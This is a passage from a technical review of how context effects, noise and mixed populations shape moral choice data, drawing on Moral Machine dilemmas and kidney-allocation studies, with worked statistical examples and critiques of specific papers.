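$$E\big[(\hat f-g)^2\big] = E\big[(f-g)^2 + 2(f-g)(\hat f-f) + (\hat f-f)^2\big].$$

The noise is gone, but the network's own errors have taken its place. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the comparison with the network is the better guide when

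$$E\big[2(f-g)(\hat f-f) + (\hat f-f)^2\big] < \sigma^2_\varepsilon.$$

The first term inside the brackets depends on how the network's errors relate to those of the simple model. The second term is the network's squared error, which shrinks as the data set grows.

The network must satisfy the inequality and also predict better than the simple model. A network that copied the simple model exactly would satisfy the inequality, because the left side would be zero or negative, but comparing the two would reveal no errors. Agrawal and colleagues used better prediction as their practical test, because nobody can check the inequality without knowing $f$.

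The network had also learned from many similar dilemmas, so the 649 answers did not mislead it. But if an error affected all the similar dilemmas in the same way, the network would learn that error rather than correct it. The method also does little to reduce noise in dilemmas with thousands of answers, because the recorded share is already accurate if the answers are genuine.

Agrawal and colleagues ran a more automatic search that started with 1,562 features, including interactions between two or three inputs, and repeatedly discarded those whose weights could plausibly be zero. After 14 rounds, 181 features remained and accuracy was 75.8 per cent, slightly below the 76.0 per cent reached with the six contrasts. A rule that puts humans before animals depends on everyone present, so a model built from interactions of limited size, such as a k-additive set function, would need interactions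 among about 20 characters to express it.

### Whom the added features depend on

The hybrid model's largest errors relative to the network were in choices between a human crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally. In the five worst cases, between 20 and 37 per cent of respondents chose to kill the human, but the model predicted 64 to 75 per cent. Its combined penalties for swerving and illegal crossing outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that favours the human side whenever the choice is between humans and animals, and similar rules for age, sex, fitness, status and number. Together, the rules cover the six characteristics that the website was designed to test.

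The rule about humans and animals has the form of a cross-option interaction, because a human gets the bonus only when the other side consists of animals. But with one character on each side, fixed scores could produce the same choices by giving every human a higher value. The rule differs from an additive model in larger groups, because its bonus is the same for one human against one dog as for five humans against five dogs. Curvature in the value of a group could have a similar effect. Mixed groups would help distinguish the two explanations, but the website seldom compared a mixed group with an all-human or all-animal one.

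Other features depend on who is in the same group. In the later rounds, Agrawal and colleagues distinguished groups made up only of children from groups of children and adults, and combined these features with whether the crossing was legal. A child's protection can then depend on whether an adult is crossing with them, which is a within-group interaction. Some features belong to both types, such as one that applies only when a group with a child and an adult faces a group with an old person and an adult.

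In the final model, separate rules account for most of the preference for humans, so the character values alone don't show how much respondents valued each character. A man's own value is 0.339 and a dog's is 0.333, so anyone who used these values without the rules would treat a dog much like a man.

The weights of the rules are also hard to interpret individually. The humans-against-animals rule has a weight of 1.034, which is about the difference between the weights of two related features, humans in the car's path (0.828) and animals in the car's path (−0.207). The same pattern recurs for age and sex. This suggests that the features overlap completely, in which case many other sets of weights would give the same predictions.

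### Adding an adult to both sides

Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings in new experiments. They *preregistered* their predictions, meaning they recorded them before collecting the answers. They recruited 2,086 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person answered 28 dilemmas, including attention checks and some dilemmas added only for variety.

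The experiment most relevant to additivity compared a choice between a child and an old person with the same choice after an adult was added to each side. All the characters in a dilemma were the same sex. On the original website, adding the adults had made little difference when the child's side was crossing legally or there was no signal, but it had lowered the share of respondents who saved that side by 11 to 13 percentage points when it was crossing illegally. Agrawal and colleagues' explanation is that a child may not know better than to cross on red but an adult should, so a group that includes an adult is more responsible and loses more of its claim to protection.

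They predicted a difference in the four comparisons where the child's side was crossing illegally and none in the other eight. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, and seven of the eight predictions of no difference held. The table gives the share of answers that saved the child's side in the four cases with a predicted difference. The follow-up figures are reproduced from the study's supplement and are based on 489 answers to each version.

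| Child's side crossing illegally | Website: no adults | Website: adults added | Follow-up: no adults | Follow-up: adults added | p in follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy's side in the car's path | 64% | 52% | 64% | 71% | .024 |
| Old man's side in the car's path | 72% | 60% | 75% | 81% | .030 |
| Girl's side in the car's path | 66% | 53% | 65% | 70% | .152 |
| Old woman's side in the car's path | 72% | 61% | 73% | 81% | .001 |

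Adding adults weakened the preference for the child's side on the website, but the printed figures show it strengthening that preference in the follow-up. The text describes the follow-up as confirming the website's pattern, so two columns in the supplement may be swapped. If they aren't, the effect changed direction and the explanation about responsibility fails. The count of three out of four is the same in both cases, because the tests checked only for a difference in either direction. Agrawal and colleagues have published the raw answers, which should show whether the columns were swapped.

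No majority preference reversed, because most respondents saved the child's side in every version. The lowest share in the table is 52 per cent, and swapping the columns would not change that. It is less clear whether any individual's preference reversed. If similar people saw both versions on the website and everyone always chose the side they preferred, the fall from 66 to 53 per cent would mean that at least 13 per cent of people switched from the girl's side to the old woman's. But if people's answers are partly random, everyone could have kept the same preference and held it less firmly.

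The follow-up provides moderate statistical evidence. Only one comparison showed a difference where none was predicted (p = .013), but the evidence for that difference is stronger than for two of the three predicted ones. Combining the comparisons strengthens the evidence a little. The versions differed by an average of 6.5 points when the child's side was crossing illegally and 2.0 points otherwise. These averages are about 2.8 standard errors apart if the answers are independent, so the effect of the added adults does seem to depend on who is crossing illegally.

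An interaction between the child, the adult and illegal crossing fits the website's answers better than a simpler model like that of Kim and colleagues, which counts each person crossing on red, though the follow-up leaves the interaction's direction in doubt. When the child's side is crossing illegally, the adult added to that side is too, while the other adult is crossing legally. In the simpler model, the adults would therefore weaken the preference for the child's side without any interaction between adult and child. But that model also implies that adding adults should strengthen the preference when the child's side is crossing legally, which the website's answers do not show. With a girl crossing legally in the car's path, 89 per cent saved her alone and 87 per cent saved her side with the adult.

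### Criminals, dogs and missing signals

The second experiment tested whether people favour criminals over animals less strongly than they favour other humans over animals. Respondents chose whether to save a dog or a human, who was either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal in 63 to 78 per cent of answers and the others in 79 to 91 per cent, and all 18 comparisons were significant. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanisation, citing as support that their model needed a separate rule for choices between criminals and animals.

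The experiment cannot establish this by itself, because a model that gives criminals a low fixed score also predicts that people will save them less often. To show a cross-option interaction, the experiment would have to show that people save criminals over dogs less often than their choices between criminals and other humans would predict. On the website, most people saved the dog when the criminal was crossing illegally, but in the experiment most people saved the criminal in every version.

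The third experiment used dilemmas with no crossing signal. Agrawal and colleagues predicted that people would give the benefit of the doubt to someone in the car's path whom they already favoured, such as a woman or an athlete, but not to a man or a large person. All eight predictions held, four of a difference and four of no difference. With no signal, respondents saved a man in the car's path in 14 per cent of answers, well below the 25 per cent average of the versions in which he was crossing legally and illegally. For a woman in the car's path, the figures were 55 and 50 per cent, not a significant difference.

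Part of this asymmetry would appear without any interaction, because equal changes in utility don't produce equal changes in probability in a Luce model. If a signal raised or lowered the man's utility by 1, his share would move from 14 per cent to about 31 or 6 per cent. The average of those is 18, which is 4 points above 14 and so accounts for 4 of the 11 points. For someone near 50 per cent, a Luce model predicts almost no gap.

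### Later uses of the data

In *ConjointNet*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted another neural network to a nearly identical set of 15,224,624 answers. They report 78.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.9 per cent for a linear model. This seven-point gain probably exaggerates the importance of context effects. The linear model is as accurate as Agrawal and colleagues' summed character values, and in that earlier study, adding swerving and illegal crossing to the model closed more than half of the gap. The 78.9 per cent is also not directly comparable with the earlier network's 76.8 per cent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues held out about 30 per cent of the data, but they do not state that they kept all the answers to the same dilemma together. If they did not, their network could have learned the usual answer to a dilemma in training and then been tested on the same dilemma.

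Other researchers have adopted the method rather than the data. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) automates parts of the search for missing features. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* applies the method to choices between options with several attributes, using a large model of human behaviour as the reference predictor.

Studies from 2026 that use the Moral Machine answers mostly leave interactions aside. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits fixed Bradley-Terry weights for 24 features in each of 137 countries. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) keeps only respondents with 100 to 500 answers and screens out bots, which might exclude the kind of answers behind the 649. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models 10,000 dilemmas and compares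 their answers with people's on nine average effects, such as the preference for the young over the old. A language model could match people on all nine effects and still judge a group of a child and an adult quite differently than people do.

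## Decision rules that produce context effects

Other researchers model the procedure a person uses to compare two recipients, whereas Agrawal and colleagues added features until their model fit. A person might ignore small differences, for example, or treat one dependent the same as three. Such rules can look like interactions in a regression, although each needs only one or two parameters. These researchers also study choices between two kidney patients.

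### How interviewees compared kidney patients

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* The interviewees imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new allocation rules. They said which features of a patient should count, then thought aloud while choosing between two patients in each of three cases.

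The first pair was tailored to each interviewee so that two features they had called relevant favoured different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and described patients by the years of life they would gain, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious crimes. The researchers chose these two pairs because many people in an earlier study had changed their answers to them. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the whole team developed themes from the codes.

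Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. Four counted waiting time only between five and ten years, the range the interviewer had given as the average life expectancy on dialysis. Two said that child dependents matter only when the children, or the patient, are young.

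Other rules depended on how the two patients compared. Seven interviewees set aside differences they considered small. One of them ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and based the decision on a five-year difference in life gained. Another interviewee looked at years of life first and considered dependents "only if the first factor is close". A third interviewee gave waiting time more weight in one pair than in another because the patients in that pair were more alike in other respects.

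Keswani and colleagues argue that a weighted sum of features cannot capture such reasoning. Yet when they showed the interviewees five descriptions of decision strategies, most said that weighting the features and adding them up was closest to their own. The interviewees could rank the weights but not put numbers on them. Some confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend, and four changed their minds during the interview about which features were relevant. The study is good evidence that people give such rules as reasons. With 20 people and three pairs each, it can't show how common the rules are or how consistently people follow them.

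### Which of these rules are context effects

Someone who considers only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, gives each patient the same value whichever patient they are compared with. So does someone who counts dependents only when the patient is young. Neither rule produces a context effect, and a Luce model with one fixed score per patient can represent both, although a model that computes the score as a weighted sum of the raw features cannot.

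Ignoring small differences is a context effect, because whether a difference is small depends on the other patient. Suppose a respondent chooses the patient who would gain more years of life if the gap is at least five years. Otherwise she chooses the one with more dependents, and if they have the same number, she picks at random. She sometimes makes mistakes, so let the patient her rule favours have a utility advantage of 1, which means she follows the rule 73 per cent of the time. Patient B has no dependents and would gain more years than patient A. The table shows A's utility minus B's.

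| Extra years B would gain | A has no dependents | A has one dependent | Effect of the dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A regression would show a cross-option interaction between A's dependent and B's extra years. The rule has two parameters, the threshold of five years and the utility advantage of 1, while a regression with a separate effect for every gap, with and without the dependent, has ten.

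An analyst could use fewer parameters by modelling the effect of having a dependent as a linear function of the gap. The best-fitting line through the last column starts at 1.3 and falls by 0.15 for each year of the gap. At a gap of 14 years, the line predicts an effect of −0.8, so having a dependent would count against A, whereas under the rule the effect stays at zero.

The rule can also produce a cycle. Let patient X gain 20 years and have no dependents, Y gain 16 years and have one, and Z gain 12 years and have two. The respondent usually chooses Y over X and Z over Y, because the gap in years gained is only four in each pair. But she usually chooses X over Z, because that gap is eight years. No set of fixed scores can reproduce these three preferences.

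### Axioms for a two-stage model

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage model based partly on the interviews. First, an *editing rule* transforms each feature of a patient, for example by applying a threshold, taking a logarithm or setting an irrelevant feature to zero. Then a fixed rule, such as the Bradley-Terry formula or a simple count of points, combines the edited features and compares the two patients.

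They derive versions of this model from five axioms. Let $H(x, y)$ be the probability that a person chooses patient $x$ over patient $y$.

1. *Complementarity*: the order of presentation doesn't matter, so $H(x, y) = 1 - H(y, x)$.
2. *Weak transitivity*: one continuous function gives $H(x, z)$ from $H(x, y)$ and $H(y, z)$, whoever the three patients are.
3. *Codomain span*: for any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is an opponent against whom the person would choose that patient with that probability.
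4. *Noninteractive compositionality*: if two features of a patient change, the effects of changing each one alone determine the effect of changing both.
5. *Conditionally interactive compositionality*: the fourth axiom holds for all features except those in a chosen set $\omega$, whose values may alter the effects of the others.

Cousins and colleagues prove that the first three axioms imply a scale on which preferences add up:

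$$\sigma^{-1}(H(x, z)) = \sigma^{-1}(H(x, y)) + \sigma^{-1}(H(y, z)).$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns differences in score into probabilities. In the Bradley-Terry model it is the logistic curve, and the equation is then the product rule in logarithms. Fixed scores follow from choosing any patient $r$ as a reference and defining $h(x) = \sigma^{-1}(H(x, r))$. By complementarity, $\sigma^{-1}(H(r, y)) = -h(y)$, which gives

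$$H(x, y) = \sigma\big(h(x) - h(y)\big).$$

The fourth axiom makes $h(x)$ a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. Replacing it with the fifth lets the curves depend on the features in $\omega$:

$$h(x) = \sum_i h_i(x_i;\, x_\omega).$$

The paper calls $\omega$ the decision context, but $x_\omega$ contains only features of patient $x$, so $h(x)$ doesn't depend on the other patient. The model can therefore represent a person who counts dependents only when the patient is young, but not the interviewee who considered dependents only when the years of life were close, or the one whose weight on waiting time depended on how similar the patients were.

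Cousins and colleagues prove that their first three axioms together imply a single underlying utility, although they say that the weak transitivity axiom does not assume one. The resulting model allows thresholds and interactions between a patient's own features but excludes all interactions between options.

Complementarity alone would rule out almost nothing. If three patients have scores of 1, 2 and 4, the differences between them are 1, 2 and 3. No two pairs have the same difference, so a function of the difference can assign any probability to each pair, including probabilities that form a cycle. The proof uses powers of two to extend this to any countable list of patients. A two-stage form therefore constrains the answers only if the second stage is also restricted.

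The paper acknowledges that real choices sometimes violate transitivity. It describes the axioms as an account of how people would ideally decide, and leaves open whether a model should follow that ideal or the way they actually decide.

### Accuracy on kidney choices

Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person in two existing sets of answers. Study One had 15 participants and described patients by dependents, decades of life gained, daily alcoholic drinks and crimes. Study Two had 40 participants and used elderly dependents, life gained, waiting time, working hours and obesity. After exclusions, participants averaged about 383 answers in Study One and 330 in Study Two. The researchers trained each model on 70 per cent of a person's answers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

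They also simulated 1,000 answers from each of five decision-makers whose rules came from the interviews. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions for their model with the logistic curve and for some alternatives.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Logistic regression on feature differences | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural network for the score | 90 | 78 | 77 |
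| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Random forest | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |

On real answers, the two-stage model was about as accurate as a weighted sum of features, both on average and for individual participants. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found that people change their answer to the same kidney question about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, so the two-stage model may have had little room to improve on the weighted sum. The comparison between the models does not show that predicting kidney choices requires thresholds.

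The model's main attraction is that people can read its rules. For one Study One participant, the fitted curves showed a large difference between no dependents and one, but a much smaller difference between one and two. Life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. A logistic regression picked up neither pattern but was 76 per cent accurate for this participant, compared with 78 per cent for the two-stage model. Both figures varied by four or five points across the random splits, so the two-point difference is weak evidence for the extra rules.

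The simulations are better evidence that the method can find thresholds when they exist. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to each patient with dependents, a point to each patient who had waited more than six years, and a point to whichever patient would gain more life. The fitted curves clearly showed the thresholds for dependents and waiting time.

The third point is a cross-option interaction because it goes to whichever patient has more years, however large the gap. If patients are otherwise alike, this decision-maker chooses 30 years over 20, 20 over 10, and 30 over 10 with the same probability, 84 per cent. If fixed scores with the same normally distributed noise matched the first two figures, the third would be 98 per cent.

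The two-stage model did better than logistic regression and a neural network for four of the five simulated decision-makers. It had no advantage for the fifth, which chose whichever patient was ahead on more features, possibly because that rule can produce cycles. With three features, X can be ahead of Y on two, Y ahead of Z on two, and Z ahead of X on two.

### Whether the structure prevents spurious effects

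The axioms leave far fewer parameters that could fit noise. The four features in Study One had three levels each, which makes 81 possible patients. A weighted sum has 4 free parameters, separate curves for each feature have 8, and curves that depend on one other feature have 20. A separate score for each patient would take 80 parameters, and a separate probability for each pair would take 3,240, far more than the number of answers any participant gave.

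The two-stage model has no cross-option interactions, so a few wrong answers can't cause it to fit a spurious one. Cousins and colleagues also require each curve to only rise or only fall, which rules out a fit where one dependent helps a patient's case but two harm it. These restrictions seem to help when data are scarce. With training sets of 10 to 100 answers, the model reached high accuracy with fewer answers than the alternatives, most clearly for the simulated decision-makers.

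The procedure protects less against spurious interactions between a patient's own features. For real participants, it fits a model with each feature in turn as $\omega$ and keeps the model that predicts best on a validation set. It does not consider a model without such a feature, so a participant who treats every feature separately still gets a model in which one feature can alter the effects of the others. A penalty shrinks the differences in those effects but does not usually remove them.

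The validation set is also small, with about 54 answers per participant in Study One. An accuracy of 90 per cent on 54 answers has a standard error of about four percentage points. The simulations did not test for false interactions of this kind, because the researchers left $\omega$ empty for all five simulated decision-makers.

Restrictions can also hide a real effect. The respondent in the earlier example chooses Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. If she answers all three questions equally often and follows her rule equally reliably on each, every patient is chosen as often as rejected. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are then equal, and the model predicts a 50:50 split in all three pairs. An analyst would conclude that she was indifferent, even if she followed her rule almost every time.

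A rule can fit a person's choices perfectly even if the person doesn't use it. Suppose someone always compares life gained first and looks at dependents only if there is a tie. If each feature has the levels 0, 1 and 2, a weighted sum that gives life gained a weight of 3 and dependents a weight of 1 produces the same choices, because one extra level of life gained adds 3 and the largest difference in dependents adds only 2. No number of answers to a questionnaire that uses these levels could show which of the two rules the person follows.

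In the interviews, two participants chose patient A in the third pair for different reasons. One chose A because A had a dependent, for whom ten more years with a parent would matter a great deal. The other thought the advantages and disadvantages cancelled out and chose A for having waited longer. Explanations like these can help researchers decide which rules to test, but Keswani and colleagues note that people may also be influenced by considerations they do not mention.

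### Larger menus and groups

The axioms and the tests cover choices between two individual patients. To extend the model to larger menus, Cousins and colleagues add Luce's choice axiom (IIA) and prove that $\sigma$ must then be the logistic curve. The resulting Luce model uses an edited score for each patient and therefore has no menu effects.

Another rule is to add random noise to each patient's score and choose the patient with the highest total. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every patient, adding a third patient to the menu may change the odds between the first two. But the one with the higher score remains the more likely choice, so a reversal is still impossible.

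Neither version has a rule for valuing several recipients together, but a threshold applied to a whole group could produce a reversal. Suppose a respondent gives a group 1 point if it includes any children, however many, and 0.2 points for each adult. A girl alone is then worth 1 and an old woman alone 0.2. Adding the same boy to both sides leaves the girl's group at 1 but raises the old woman's group to 1.2.

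A set function needs 31 weights to represent this simple rule for five children, and it also needs many to represent diminishing returns to group size. The kidney answers can't show whether anyone judges groups this way, because every option gave the kidney to one patient.

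## How noise and mixed populations imitate context effects

A model that can represent context effects will sometimes fit them where none exist. In an earlier example, a single mistaken click forced a pair weight into a set function. Collecting more answers removes some causes of these spurious effects but not others. One cause is *label noise*, which is variation in recorded answers that does not reflect a difference in the respondent's preferences. Apparent context effects can also arise when every answer is accurate, because respondents differ or because different kinds of respondent see different menus.

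### Too few answers

Suppose 60 per cent of people would help the girl rather than the old woman, whether or not the same man joins both sides. A researcher puts each version of the question to five people. The probability that at least three of the five choose the girl's side is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.683.$$

The two majorities disagree with probability 2 × 0.683 × 0.317, or 43 per cent, so the researcher would see a reversal in almost half of such comparisons even though the man makes no difference to anyone. The probability falls to 26 per cent with 25 people per version and to about 4 per cent with 101.

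Replacing each set of answers with its majority makes matters worse, because a model fitted to majorities gives a three-to-two vote the same weight as a five-to-zero vote. Fitting the individual answers avoids this, but a small real change is still hard to detect. With $n$ answers to each version, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is about $\sqrt{0.48/n}$, which is 31 percentage points for five answers. It would take about 190 answers per version for a ten-point change to reach two standard errors.

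Flexible models are also more likely to show context effects by chance. With 20 recipient types there are 190 possible pair weights. If an analyst tests each one at the 5 per cent level and all the true weights are zero, nine or ten will look significant on average. A large data set can have the same problem if its answers are spread over many different questions, as they are on Moral Machine.

### Random flips and lapses

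Some mistakes distort the results however many people answer. Suppose respondents record the opposite of what they prefer in a fraction $\rho$ of their answers. A true share $p$ then becomes

$$p' = (1-2\rho)\,p + \rho.$$

The table shows what happens to three utility gaps in a Luce model when respondents flip 10 per cent of their answers.

| True utility gap | True share | Recorded share | Measured gap |
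|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 1.83 |

Suppose the girl scores 1 higher than the man and the man scores 2 higher than the old woman, so the girl scores 3 higher than the old woman. The first two measured gaps add up to 2.19, but the third is only 1.83, so fixed scores no longer fit. A flexible model accounts for the difference by adding a cross-option interaction of −0.36 between the girl and the old woman.

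The same arithmetic can produce a within-group interaction. If adding a boy to one side puts it ahead by 1, adding a woman puts it ahead by 2, and adding both puts it ahead by 3, a set function fitted to the recorded answers gives the boy and the woman a pair weight of −0.36. An analyst could easily mistake this negative weight for a feeling that the second person matters less than the first.

Flips shrink large gaps more than small ones, and at a flip rate of 10 per cent no measured gap can exceed $\ln 9$, or 2.20. They therefore make a preference between two extremes look weaker than the product rule predicts, never stronger, so they cannot explain the respondent in an earlier example who chose the girl over the old woman in 90 per cent of answers when the product rule implied 69 per cent.

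Symmetric flips cannot reverse a true majority either. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\rho)\left(p - \tfrac12\right),$$

so the recorded share stays on the same side of one half as long as $\rho$ is below one half. A reversal in a large sample needs another explanation.

One-sided errors can reverse a recorded majority. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer the girl, but respondents click the left-hand option without reading in a fifth of their answers. The girl's recorded share is 64 per cent when she is on the left and 44 per cent when she is on the right. If she changes sides between two versions of a questionnaire, people's preference appears to reverse. This could happen in practice, since 61 per cent of participants in the Swedish helping study chose the first of two identical projects. Errors in real data can also fall heavily in one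 direction, as in the Moral Machine dilemma where 99.4 per cent of answers went against the humans.

A *lapse* is an answer that a respondent gives without considering the options. If respondents lapse in a fraction $\lambda$ of their answers and then pick any of the $n$ options with equal probability, option $i$ has the recorded share

$$P'(i \mid C) = (1-\lambda)\,P(i \mid C) + \frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

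With two options, choosing at random in 20 per cent of answers has the same effect as reversing 10 per cent of them. With more options, these random lapses can look like a menu effect. Suppose 20 per cent of answers are lapses and attentive respondents choose the girl over the old woman nine times in ten. The recorded shares are then 82 and 18 per cent. Now add a third recipient whom 90 per cent of attentive respondents choose, while the rest still split nine to one between the girl and the old woman. The recorded shares become 13.9 per cent for the girl and 7.5 per cent for the old woman. The odds between them fall from 4.6 to 1.9, although no attentive respondent has changed their relative preference.

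Such lapses add the same amount to every share on a menu, so they cannot change which option is chosen most often. But they can cause violations of regularity if people lapse more often on longer menus. Suppose 2 per cent of attentive respondents choose an unpopular recipient from a pair. With a lapse rate of 5 per cent, that recipient's recorded share is 4.4 per cent. If a second, equally unpopular recipient joins the menu and the lapse rate rises to 20 per cent, the first recipient's share rises to 8.2 per cent.

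### Answers that change from day to day

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people change their minds about the same two kidney patients. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, and analysed only those who gave at least 300 answers (19 and 52 people).

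For each repeated question, *stability* is the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Stability was about 99 per cent on the questions where nearly everyone agreed. On four others, where opinion was divided, participants departed from their usual answer 10.3 to 14.2 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two never changed their answer to any of the six questions.

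These rates understate the instability of someone with no preference. A person who made ten choices by tossing a coin would average 62 per cent stability rather than 50, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

On one of the divided questions, average stability was 86.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points across participants. Given these figures, the same person would give different answers on two occasions about 19 per cent of the time. An experiment that asked everyone this question once in each of two contexts would therefore find about one person in five switching, even if the context had no effect. The overall split was 52.9 to 47.1 per cent, so another sample of 52 people could easily have had the opposite majority.

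Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. Participants in Study Two had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2 per cent of the repeated questions. Their unusual answers also took longer than their usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on the question just described. Boerstler and colleagues found little sign that it mattered how many features the patients differed on.

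In the clearest pattern, people changed their answers more often when they seemed to value the two patients about equally. The researchers estimated each participant's scores with a Bradley-Terry model, and the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.54 on the three divided questions in Study Two. Part of this correlation may be an artifact, because they estimated the scores from answers that included the repeated questions. Still, a Luce model with fixed utilities would predict this pattern.

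Such instability could be noise around a fixed preference or a real change of mind. To look for changes, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs. Models of a simulated person who always followed one strict rule agreed on 88 or 89 per cent. The researchers interpret the difference as evidence that people change how they decide.

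However, this comparison cannot separate changing preferences from noise, because the simulated person never made a mistake. A person with fixed preferences who answered close questions inconsistently would also fall below 88 per cent. A fairer benchmark would be a simulated person with fixed utilities and a realistic amount of randomness.

The order of the answers would be more informative than their stability. Someone who chooses A in the first five sessions and B in the last five has the same stability as someone who chooses each five times in random order, but only the first pattern looks like a change of mind. If a questionnaire asks about single patients in week one and groups in week two, an analyst could mistake a change of mind between the weeks for a within-group interaction. Answers may also vary because someone has no preference between two patients. They can then choose either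 without making a mistake or changing their mind, though the outcome still matters a great deal to the patients.

Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, propose sampling people's preferences repeatedly over two weeks, so that a model is more likely to learn settled views. They used kidney choices that the same research group at Duke University had collected with much the same design. They gave models of the pooled answers an extra input that measured how consistently each participant chose. Across three kinds of model and two data sets, this changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points. That is weak support for the extra input, which does not show which patient a consistent participant prefers.

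Taking the majority of repeated answers reduces noise. If a person departs from a fixed preference 14 per cent of the time, and the departures are independent, the majority of five answers is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. But if the person changed their mind halfway through, the majority describes neither the old opinion nor the new one.

### Different people with fixed preferences

A population can violate IIA even if every person in it obeys IIA. Suppose respondents choose between the old woman and either the girl or the boy. Sixty per cent of them choose the child nine times in ten, and the other 40 per cent choose the old woman nine times in ten. Everyone values the two children equally and follows a Luce model with fixed utilities.

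| Menu | Girl | Boy | Old woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl and old woman | 58% | | 42% |
| Girl, boy and old woman | 32% | 32% | 36% |

Adding the boy reverses the order of the girl and the old woman because he splits the votes of people who favour children and takes few votes from everyone else. The menu effect comes from averaging people's choices, and no individual shows it.

Mixed populations can also break the product rule. Three equal groups of respondents choose between a young patient, a parent and a patient who has waited a long time. The first group ranks them in that order. The second ranks the parent first, then the long waiter, then the young patient. The third ranks the long waiter first, then the young patient, then the parent. Each group gives its first, second and third choices strengths of 100, 10 and 1, and chooses between any two patients with probabilities proportional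 to their strengths. In the pooled answers, 61 per cent choose the young patient over the parent, 61 per cent the parent over the long waiter, and 61 per cent the long waiter over the young patient. The pooled answers form a cycle although no respondent's preferences do, and a model with cross-option interactions would fit it.

Differences among people can also look like diminishing returns. Suppose half of the respondents add 4 to a group's utility for every extra child and the other half ignore the number of children. With one extra child on a side, 74.1 per cent choose that side, which implies a utility gap of 1.05. With two extra children, the share is 75.0 per cent and the gap is 1.10. A single model fitted to all respondents would give the second child almost no value, which is right for those who ignore numbers but far too low for the rest.

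But mixed preferences can't explain every apparent effect. If each person's utilities are additive, adding the same man to both sides changes nobody's utility gap, so it can't change the population's answers as long as the two versions go to similar people. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson point out in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) that mixed preferences can't violate regularity either.

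*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* replaces the single score for each patient profile with a distribution of weights on age, drinking and cancer. In its model, each person has fixed weights, which are normally distributed across the population. The model could also use each person's 28 answers together instead of treating them as coming from 28 different people.

An algorithm that drew weights from this distribution gave kidneys to patients with a typical rank of 3.24 out of 8, where 1 is the most preferred profile, compared with 3.66 for the algorithm with fixed scores. The comparison is biased towards the new algorithm, because the ranks came from the same sampled weights that it maximised. It also doesn't test whether any context effects remain once the model allows for differences among people.

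### When preferences influence the menu

In the examples so far, similar people saw each menu. *Choice set confounding* is bias that arises when the menu a person sees depends on that person's preferences. Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate it with people choosing pets, but the same numbers apply to donors choosing whom to help.

A hypothetical charity's website has 1,600 donors. Three quarters of them are child-minded, meaning they help a child rather than an old man three times in four. The others are elder-minded and help the child one time in four. Some pages also list a middle-aged man, whom nobody chooses and whose presence affects no one's preferences. The website shows this longer list to three quarters of the child-minded donors but only one quarter of the elder-minded ones, perhaps because the two groups arrive through different advertisements.

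| Donors | Saw two recipients | Chose the child | Saw three recipients | Chose the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 child-minded | 300 | 225 | 900 | 675 |
| 400 elder-minded | 300 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| All 1,600 | 600 | 300 (1/2) | 1,000 | 700 (7/10) |

The child's observed share rises from 1/2 to 7/10 when the middle-aged man joins the list. The extra recipient has no effect; the share rises because a larger proportion of the donors who saw the longer list are child-minded. If all the donors had seen both lists, the share would have been 5/8 on each. If the two kinds of donor were equally common, the observed shares would be 3/8 and 5/8, which is a full reversal.

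The observed shares would match the true ones if the website assigned menus at random or if all the donors had the same preferences. The example also violates regularity, which mixed preferences alone can't do. A rise in an option's share when another option is added is therefore good evidence of an individual context effect only if the menus don't depend on the respondents' preferences.

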